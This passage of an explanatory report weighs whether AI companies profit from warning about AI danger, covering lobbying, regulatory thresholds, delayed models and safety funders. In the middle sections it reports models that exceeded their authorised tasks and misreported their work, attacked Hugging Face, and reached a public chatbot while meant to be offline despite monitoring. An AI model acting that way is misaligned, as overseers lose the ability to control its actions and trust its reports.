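Amodei also wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and to cut off remote access from China to data centres, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He would let US states pass stricter rules than the federal ones. He rejects a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian governments might then build powerful AI first.

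A framework that Anthropic published in June would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion, according to the law firm Baker Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress in the autumn was much narrower than the November essay. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

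### The charge from the right

David Sacks, a technology investor and then the White House's chief adviser on AI, replied to Clark's speech the day after it appeared. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was harming start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. In August 2026 he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where American drivers queue for their licences. He argued that models would wait in line for approval while China went ahead without such constraints.

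Sacks made the charge at greatest length in a post on 13 September 2026, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down whenever they liked, since they set the frontier. He said they should stop pretending that they needed a suspension of antitrust law to "form a cartel", an approval process that would replace product liability, or evaluators to "police competitors who aren't even at the frontier". If they made a slowdown depend on the rules they preferred, he wrote, it would be "just another bid for regulatory capture". He also used the term "regulatory capture" for the November proposals.

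Sacks says that the companies gain from their warnings and that their remedy is bad, and he hints that they are insincere. But he does not claim in the September post that the danger is unreal. He writes that he cannot see what the companies see in their laboratories, and that he supports a slowdown if their unreleased models are frightening enough.

Either company could slow down alone, but Sacks also told them that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", and competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), which also criticizes Amodei, makes the same point. It says he wants the government involved in talks about how fast each company will move because those talks would otherwise be a problem under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Two rivals might therefore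 ask for government help because they want to form a cartel, or because they are frightened and following a lawyer's advice.

### The charge from the left

Sacks thinks Amodei would give the government too much power over AI, while Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, thinks he would leave too much with the companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he says, but writes that he is "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and expects him to revise them when they get in the company's way.

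Karpf is most sceptical about the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are backed by a government and the threat of heavy fines. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at about $400,000 a year. He predicts that evaluators who earn a fifth as much for similar work will end up applying for those jobs, and that the arrangement will come to resemble the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose the energy company's fraud. The November essay meets part of this objection by proposing to write evaluators into law, but they could still be tempted by better-paid jobs at the companies they evaluate.

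In *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*, computer scientist Talia Ringer (2026) argues that warnings about machines that may set out to destroy humanity let companies "launder responsibility" to tools they chose to build. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, says such warnings distract from existing dangers. She points out in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* that armed forces already kill people with the help of AI.

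These critics describe four ways in which a warning could pay, and a company might profit from one of them and lose by another.

### Rules that small rivals cannot afford

A safety audit costs roughly the same whether a company is large or small, so it takes a bigger share of a small company's income. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's sales were running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026. If testing, audits and reports cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend 0.03 per cent of its revenue on them, a company with sales of $500 million would spend 4 per cent, and a ten-person start-up could not pay at all. The Washington Examiner compares this to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design an approval process so costly that no generic drug reaches the market.

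Amodei's main reply is that the rules he supports exempt small companies. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), he pointed out that SB 53, a California AI safety law that Anthropic had backed, applies only to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them buy from Anthropic. In August 2026 he said the company tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage.

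This answer is good for a ten-person start-up but less good for a serious challenger. Under Anthropic's framework, a new company that raised billions of dollars and spent more than $1 billion a year on research would have to comply before it had sold anything. It would also be a rival, whereas most small start-ups are customers.

Open models are the other weak point. In July 2026, Amodei said that every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should pass safety tests before release, and that less capable models from start-ups and universities should be exempt (Quartz, 2026). Townhall puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. If the law defined "sufficiently capable" as a fixed level, open models would reach it a few months after the best closed models did. The tests might be harder for open models to pass, because a developer cannot recall a model that people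 have already downloaded. If the level rose as the best models improved, most open models would not have to take the tests.

The effect of the waiting period also depends on whom it covers. If only the leaders had to wait 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, their rivals could make up to three of those four months. If everyone had to wait, the companies' relative positions would stay much the same. Critics can cite the September essay, in which Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

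A rule that favours big companies may still be worth having. Kahn notes that restaurant chains can meet food-safety rules more easily than family businesses, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. Sam Peltzman made a similar point about drug testing when he qualified Stigler's theory.

### Danger as proof of power

On this account, the warning is an advertisement, because a model that could seize control of the internet could presumably also do a great deal of office work. It works best on people who buy shares or software in the hope of enormous gains. Karpf notes that Anthropic has been telling investors about a potential market worth $30 trillion. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, told the Los Angeles Times that calls for caution also make the biggest companies look like the safest bet for investors and for suppliers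 such as Nvidia. He said this helps those companies build a "moat" against smaller competitors.

These two messages are in tension. Investors may pay more for a company with powerful technology, and still more if its managers seem careful, but they should pay less if the technology might attack its customers or provoke a ban. Townhall cites a report that Anthropic would list a backlash against AI among the risks in its share offering. The investor Gavin Baker has criticised Amodei for turning the public against AI, which he thinks is hurting business and increasing opposition to data centres. If Baker is right, the warnings are costly advertising, although Anthropic might gain from them while the industry as a whole loses. Amodei answered that warnings are not the main cause of the public's dislike of AI. He called it "a crisis of trust" and said that companies had not yet delivered the benefits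 they promised.

The age of the warnings is also a difficulty for the advertising theory. In 2016, five years before they helped to found Anthropic, Amodei and Clark wrote about AI that pursues the wrong goal. They cannot have been promoting Anthropic's shares, though they worked for another AI company at the time.

### Attention drawn away from present harms

Politicians and journalists who spend a month on extinction have less time for data centres' electricity use, surveillance, or AI in weapons. This benefits an AI company because rules on those subjects would immediately reduce its sales or raise its costs, whereas a rule about superintelligence may cost it nothing for years. Shoker says that the change of subject puts Silicon Valley "in a more comfortable position".

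By September 2026 this account had become harder to apply. The warnings drew on break-ins that had already happened, and they led reporters to ask how companies had tested the models responsible. Amodei's proposals would also soon burden companies with tests and waiting periods. But none of his five principles would limit surveillance or military use, so Shoker's complaint about what the companies leave out stands even if they did not intend to distract anyone.

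The companies say little in direct reply. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to a recent pause in training its most advanced models.

### Liability moved to the state

Under product liability, a company pays for damage that its product causes. If the agents Amodei fears did $300 billion of harm and a court made Anthropic pay for all of it, the payment would equal almost a third of the company's value in May 2026. If government approval also protected the company from lawsuits, victims or taxpayers would bear that loss instead. Sacks suspects that the companies want this protection, and Townhall observed that the September essay never mentioned product liability.

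In his November essay, Amodei rejected the liability shield that Sacks had described. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as writing that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability".

Amodei wants companies to pay when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", and a company that had passed every official test could show a court the results as evidence of care. Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove that the maker was careless. The European Union will apply strict liability to stand-alone software from 9 December 2026, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

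Ringer's complaint about responsibility is partly separate, because it concerns blame as well as legal damages. A company attracts less anger when people read in a headline that an AI escaped than when they read that the company ran a badly designed test. But the warnings can also increase the blame, because a company that has published a prediction of a disaster will find it hard to argue to a jury that nobody could have foreseen it.

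### Critics who think the danger is real

Some of the harshest critics of the companies' warnings are more afraid of AI than the companies are. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over concerns like Coxon's, and he advised Coxon before the resignation. He told the Los Angeles Times that the companies' talk serves to "dissipate and redirect this political will that has built up". He thinks people are right to be alarmed, but that the companies are directing that alarm toward measures too weak to protect them.

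Amodei's plan competes with much stricter measures. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. A legislator who finds that too drastic can vote for waiting periods and audits instead and tell voters that the problem is under control. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, warn that companies might then "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, agrees with much of the November essay but doubts that Anthropic's lobbyists will fight for it.

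If these critics are right, the closest precedent is leaded petrol. In 1925 Robert Kehoe promised that its makers would stop selling it as soon as anyone showed an actual hazard, and his industry then did most of the research into its hazards. In November, Amodei wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". His plan is stronger than Kehoe's promise because it would let outsiders test the product and let the government block it. But both would require a law that Congress has not passed, and until it does, Anthropic decides for itself when to stop.

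A weakness of Kokotajlo's argument is its assumption that the public would have supported stronger action if the companies had kept quiet. Sanders cited the admissions of "the very people building this technology" when he announced his bill, so warnings from inside the industry may have strengthened the case for a ban as well as offering a way to avoid one.

### What each mechanism predicts

The four mechanisms lead to different expectations about how a company would behave.

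| Alleged mechanism | Conduct that would fit it | Conduct that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that rivals cannot afford | Seeking the same fixed costs for everyone and opposing exemptions | Accepting rules that bind only the largest companies or slow the leader most |
| Danger as proof of power | Warning most loudly before launches and share sales, while still selling the models | Publishing embarrassing failures, or giving up large sales to hold a model back |
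| Attention drawn from present harms | Backing rules on distant risks while fighting rules on surveillance, weapons or data centres | Accepting costly rules on both |
| Liability moved to the state | Asking for approval to block lawsuits, or for federal law to override state claims | Supporting liability that survives approval, above all strict liability |

Some of this conduct is ambiguous. Holding a model back for a few weeks costs money but also signals to investors that the model is formidable, so a long, expensive delay is better evidence against the advertising theory than a short one. An exemption for small firms does little harm to a leading company if none of them could have caught up anyway, so the company's attitude to a challenger just above the threshold is more informative.

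The timing of a company's warnings helps identify its motive only when fear and profit would lead it to speak at different times. A company acting out of fear would warn after incidents and sudden advances, even if the news was bad for its share price, while one seeking profit would warn when it needed money or when a legislature was drafting rules. In September 2026 all of these happened at once, so the timing of a warning made then is not a useful test of motive.

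According to Kokotajlo's theory, a company that wanted to use up public alarm would push a mild bill hardest when a strict one had a real chance of passing, and would lose interest in the mild bill once that chance was gone.

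## Whether AI companies' conduct fits the charge

Critics say that AI companies could profit from public fear because it could lead to rules that rivals cannot afford to follow, make AI products more appealing by making them seem dangerous, draw attention away from present harms, and help the companies escape lawsuits. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have behaved too differently for a single verdict to fit them all.

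### Lobbying in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington

In September 2022, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, OpenAI sent officials a paper arguing that GPT-3, then its main language model, was not in itself a high-risk system. Time magazine revealed this in June 2023, a month after Sam Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. Google and Microsoft had also argued that the burden should fall on whoever put a general model to a risky use. The final Act nevertheless places extra duties on the makers of the most powerful general models. It presumes that any general model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations belongs to this group. In July 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to sign the voluntary code that explains how to meet those duties, but Meta refused.

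California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers to test whether their most expensive models could help someone cause mass casualties or attack infrastructure. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reports that Meta said the bill would "deter AI innovation" and that Google said it would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. OpenAI also opposed the bill, fifteen months after Altman's testimony, arguing that such rules were a federal matter. Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, including by removing a new state office that would have overseen the law. After legislators made many of the changes, Anthropic told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Newsom vetoed it.

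Its milder successor, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Meta and OpenAI were among its most vocal opponents, according to GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*. Trade groups whose members include Google and Meta also opposed it, according to Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom’s Tech Ties With AI Bill*. Anthropic endorsed it days before it passed. Anthropic (2025) wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed, so the bill would require little change from the company.

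The federal dispute is mainly about *pre-emption*, the power of Congress to override state laws. OpenAI wants only federal rules, while Anthropic has supported state laws in California and New York, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). In 2025 Dario Amodei wrote against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Reason, a libertarian magazine, interpreted this as asking the government to obstruct his rivals.

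The companies and their leaders also spent money on the 2026 elections. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by a group that backs stricter rules, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million to a rival group that wants a single, lighter national standard, although OpenAI says it is independent of that group. In September, as public alarm grew, Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Meta put $65 million into its own political groups and later withdrew $25 million.

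George Stigler's theory of regulation predicts that the biggest companies would welcome such rules, but three of the four mostly fought them. They may have preferred no rule to one that hurt small rivals more than themselves. If so, they were not using fear to obtain the rule. OpenAI's record raises a different doubt, about whether the company meant what Altman told the Senate.

### Who would have to comply

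The claim that safety rules shut out small rivals depends on where the rules begin to apply. The main American proposals set these thresholds:

| Proposal | Developers who would face the main duties |
|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Those whose model cost more than $100 million to train or passed a computing limit |
| Anthropic's transparency proposal (2025) | Those with revenue of about $100 million a year, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending |
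| SB 53 (2025, signed) | Those with revenue above $500 million and a model that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train |
| House discussion draft (June 2026) | Those with revenue above $500 million and one of the most powerful models |
| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | Those with a model that took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and either AI revenue above $500 million or research spending above $1 billion |

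The figures for SB 53 come from the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Goodwin also notes that smaller companies with a model above the computing limit have some lighter duties. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the law covers about five to eight companies. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the House draft, and PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* gives the thresholds in Anthropic's 2025 proposal.

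Of the five, only Anthropic's 2025 proposal would clearly have covered a start-up with $200 million in revenue, $300 million in research spending and a model that cost $50 million to train. A better-funded challenger that spent $1.5 billion a year on research but had sold nothing would escape the main duties of SB 53 and the House draft. Anthropic's framework would cover it once its model passed the computing limit.

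Amodei cites SB 53's $500 million threshold as proof that Anthropic does not want to burden small companies. But a California Assembly analysis shows that legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to meet opponents' concerns. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits.

Anthropic's wider reach has an innocent explanation. A rule based only on revenue would miss a dangerous model that hasn't earned anything yet. And the 2025 proposal mainly asked companies to publish information, which is cheaper than passing a government test. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up meeting the threshold the company had in mind. But WIRED named Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral as potential rivals that might meet it before long.

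Regulation may also affect exempt companies indirectly. Many start-ups build on models that others release for free, and Meta argued that SB 1047 would discourage such releases by making developers responsible for what other people did with their code. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute the claim that revenue exemptions spare them the burden of regulation.

Anthropic's approach to Chinese competitors fits the charge better. In June 2026 it accused Alibaba of systematically questioning its models to copy their abilities. Some AI researchers argued in WIRED that this was another form of regulatory capture, because a ban on freely downloadable Chinese models would push thousands of American businesses towards paid services like Anthropic's. The accusation could serve this commercial interest even if it is accurate.

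Meta, Google and OpenAI fought most of the rules, so the theory that companies use fear to price out rivals does not hold for them. It is somewhat plausible for Anthropic, whose proposals would spare nearly all small companies but burden a few well-funded challengers. Nobody has shown that Anthropic intended to burden those challengers.

### The price of holding back

A *costly signal* is an act that would lose a speaker too much to be worth doing unless they believed what they were saying. A company that keeps a finished model off the market loses sales and gives rivals time to catch up. If it loses more than it gains in publicity, its decision is hard to explain as advertising.

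Anthropic's best claim to such a signal is Mythos. According to Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, Anthropic said the model was too dangerous to release publicly when it announced it in early April 2026. It gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post. That is a serious loss in an industry where the leaders are usually a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's sales, by Kahn's figures, rose from a pace of about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May. The announcement also advertised the model's power to every potential customer. Holding Mythos back was probably both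 a real sacrifice and excellent publicity, and outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic lost or gained more from it.

OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, was much worse publicity. The model sometimes went beyond its authorised task and did not accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The news broke the day before OpenAI's developer conference, where a company would normally show off a new product.

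Software that misreports its work does not impress customers, so Astra is poor evidence for the advertising theory. It is only moderate evidence that OpenAI feared catastrophe, because a company might withhold an unreliable product for ordinary commercial reasons. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, which limited the cost of withholding the earlier model.

OpenAI also stopped work after two accidents. It paused parts of its training for two weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. On 20 September, a model that was supposed to be offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most powerful models until it had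 added precautions. One would expect a frightened company to pause after such incidents, but a company worried only about lawsuits might have done the same.

Anthropic's six-week training delay is weaker evidence. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company would start training its next model in January instead of November, to improve security and its control over the model's behaviour. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check either date, and that the company's new products had arrived on schedule in September and November. It adds that the company had told investors in October to expect a delay of more than a month. That disclosure is a reason to believe the delay is real, since a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors.

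Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Some of the rise may not have been a response to the essay, because funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock at that day's close. But investors clearly did not expect the delay to cost the company much. Unless Anthropic extends the delay well beyond January, it looks more like a way to get publicity at little cost than credible evidence that the company is worried about safety.

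Anthropic has also loosened a promise that had become inconvenient to keep. In 2023 it promised to define the safeguards for each level of risk before training a model at the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of protection before it had fully defined the safeguards for the fourth. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and that the current version did define the capabilities that would trigger the fourth level. Because a company can rewrite such a promise, making one is much weaker evidence of sincerity than declining to sell a product.

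### When the government acted

The US government forced the largest interruption to Anthropic's business. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting developers to show the government their most advanced models before release. The arrangement was voluntary, but *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes it as "backed by the threat" of export controls. Ten days later the government used those controls to bar foreigners from Mythos and Fable 5, Anthropic's two most powerful models. Anthropic took both offline for everyone, and they stayed offline for nearly three weeks. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) calls the government's action the most significant intrusion by officials into an AI company's operations to that point.

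Anthropic objected to the order, so the order is not evidence of whether the company believed its own warnings. But it does show that warnings can hurt the company that issues them. A company that publicly calls its model too dangerous to release gives officials a reason to restrict it, whether or not that was their reason here. A company trying to capture its regulator would also hope for gentler treatment than this order.

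The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry is even weaker evidence of whether the companies are sincere. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Anthropic has said the inquiry could be costly. Neither company volunteered for it, and it concerns how they treated customers, not whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

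### Does danger sell?

Experimental evidence suggests that a warning can attract people. In 1996 the psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack published experiments on labels for violent television. Students read descriptions of programmes and rated how much they wanted to watch them. Labels that warned about violence increased interest in the violent programmes, but labels that only described the content did not. Bushman and Stack compared the effect to the appeal of forbidden fruit.

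This makes the advertising theory plausible for a curious person deciding whether to try a chatbot. It is less relevant to a bank or hospital deciding whether to trust a model with its records, because the students risked an unpleasant evening at most. The experiments also measured interest, not purchases.

Warnings may bring a company a more reliable benefit in hiring. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because it was known for responsible practices, and that this reputation sometimes attracts customers too. In a business where a few researchers can make a large difference, a reputation for caution could offset some of the disadvantage of a delay. A company that only pretended to be cautious would risk losing the staff it had attracted if they found out.

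The advertising theory explains some of the publicity around Mythos and the November delay, but not Astra or the pauses after accidents. Even for Mythos, publicity is unlikely to have been the only purpose of a four-month wait.

### Warnings from before there was anything to sell

The fear is much older than the companies. In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human abilities and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, the study of control systems, warned in 1960 that a machine might act too fast for people to stop it, so they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it was the one they really wanted. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described how a machine that could design better machines might set off an "intelligence explosion". He thought such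 a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Amodei's first major contribution was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper he wrote with five other researchers while at Google. Its main example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody told it not to, or covers up a mess because its designers rewarded it for seeing none. The paper is about accidents and does not predict human extinction. Two of the problems it describes are still central to the companies' warnings: rewards that a machine can exploit, and the difficulty of supervising work that people cannot easily check.

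These dates show that AI companies did not invent the danger to sell their products. Turing, Wiener and Good had no AI products to promote. The 2016 paper is weaker evidence, because some of the researchers who wrote it already worked for AI companies.

A new party can still make use of an old fear, as the Pentagon did with Filipinos' distrust of vaccines. The early warnings also cannot show that a particular model is dangerous today. Turing and Good were independent of the industry, but they were reasoning about machines that did not yet exist, so their warnings are better evidence of the idea's age than of the current level of risk.

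### Extinction and everyday harms

In a 2025 paper, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction theory in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits. They had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick convenient results afterwards. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Whichever headlines they saw, people worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

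The experiments are good evidence that one fear does not simply replace the other in the public's mind. However, reading a few headlines is different from seeing extinction stories for a month, and the experiments did not measure how legislators spend their time.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) analyse the distraction argument, which holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. In their version, it does so through four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, turns public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. For each effect, they ask whether it is real, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

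Swoboda and colleagues find most of the links in the distraction argument weak and conclude that it is largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear does. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries because they are rich and powerful, and they usually play down risks. California governor Gavin Newsom signed laws against deepfakes and other current problems in the same year that he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist, since cleaning biased material out of training data, for instance, might do little to prevent a catastrophe.

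One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk and so has a stake in that conclusion. They found limited evidence that companies steer discussion towards future risks. Their evidence is public and easy to check, but part of it is dated because they wrote before Anthropic's campaign of 2026. *Anthropic’s Advanced AI Framework* (2026) covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research that could worsen the other three, but leaves out jobs, children's safety and surveillance. WIRED found that the leading companies had put considerably less political effort into state laws on voters' more common worries, including jobs, data centres and the effects of chatbots on children. Fernandez said Anthropic was eager to work with legislators on such issues.

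Anthropic has also lobbied for data-centre development in California, spending at least $90,000 in a year, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). That is little beside the $40 million it gave for the elections, but it fits the distraction theory.

The strongest evidence against the theory, at least for Anthropic, is the company's dispute with the Pentagon. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration responded by banning the company from Pentagon work, which put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk. A company trying to keep surveillance and weapons out of the news would be unlikely to choose a dispute about them.

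Talk of extinction does not seem to make the public care less about present harms. Critics rightly point out that the companies favour laws on catastrophe over laws on everyday harms. But the companies may do so because they think catastrophe matters more, because such laws cost them less for now, or both.

### Who pays for the damage

The record offers little support for the claim that Anthropic wants government approval to protect it from lawsuits. Its June framework states that complying with federal rules should not give a company immunity, a safe harbour or "a presumption against liability". Ruling out that presumption goes further than a promise to oppose immunity, because a company that had complied could not argue that a court should presume it blameless. But Anthropic has not asked for strict liability.

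For OpenAI, Google and Meta, the closest test is SB 1047, which included liability provisions. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, thought these provisions frightened the industry most. But resisting liability is ordinary corporate behaviour, and it differs from accepting government approval in exchange for protection. OpenAI's preference for federal rules could lead to such an exchange if Congress overrode state-law claims as well as state regulations, but the preference alone does not show that OpenAI wants one.

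### The bill that Anthropic circulated

The best support for Daniel Kokotajlo's suspicion that companies use up public alarm on weak measures is the bill that Anthropic shared privately with congressional offices in autumn 2026. Anthropic was publicly asking for the industry to slow down, but its draft set a high bar for blocking a model, let only the Commerce Department ask a court to do so, and overrode some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants much stricter rules, argues in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic seemed more afraid of what the government might do to it than of a government too weak to restrain the industry.

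The draft would be of little use against rivals because it would restrain so little. Even the attack on Hugging Face would not have met its threshold for blocking a model. The draft was also weaker in important respects than the FRONTIER Act, a bill that members of both parties had already introduced. Charlie Bullock of LawAI still called the draft "pretty reasonable". He suggested that someone who took safety seriously might limit the government's power to shut models down if they feared that a president would abuse it against a company he disliked. That fear had some basis, because Anthropic had lost access to its own best models for nearly three weeks that June.

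Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered the critics in a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the draft's thresholds came from California law, that it left state liability law in place, and that it would let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. He promised to revise the language on state laws. Amodei went further in his November essay, proposing to leave states mostly free to pass stricter rules.

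The November essay counts against Kokotajlo's theory, because Anthropic asked for more after the criticism instead of defending the mild bill. But an essay costs less than a lobbying campaign, and Anthropic has not yet produced a bill with the speed limits the essay describes. The new Congress, including several members Anthropic's money helped elect, meets in January 2027. A better test of the company's intentions will be whether its lobbyists then push for the November proposals or for something closer to the October draft.

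## Donors, investors and governments with a stake in the AI debate

Groups other than AI companies also have a stake in how dangerous the public thinks AI is. A few rich donors pay for much of the research and campaigning on catastrophic AI risk, and the largest donor owns part of Anthropic. Chipmakers, investors and officials who call the danger exaggerated would lose money or influence if governments slowed the industry.

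### The "doomer industrial complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks claimed that Americans distrust AI because a "Doomer Industrial Complex" has paid to frighten them. He was relying on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Weiss-Blatt has mapped hundreds of think tanks, non-profits, university laboratories and blogs concerned with AI catastrophe. She traces much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. The donors include Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She counts more than $1 billion in donations from them and calls the resulting movement "top down".

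Her total now looks low. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says that it expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026 alone. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, estimates what the others give. The five largest, in millions of dollars, are:

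| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351 | over 1,000 | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | Donors whom it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | A Swiss non-profit that also invests for profit |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | Tallinn |

With the smaller funders, the total for 2026 comes to about $1.8 billion, though the bulletin warns that some money may appear twice.

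Much of this money pays for research. Coefficient Giving describes three grants totalling almost $300 million: $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation that studies how to make AI pursue the goals people intend; more than $70 million to the laboratory Redwood Research; and $68 million to Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI's progress. None of the three is mainly a campaigning group. But Coefficient Giving has a policy team in Washington, and its published totals do not show how much it spends on persuasion.

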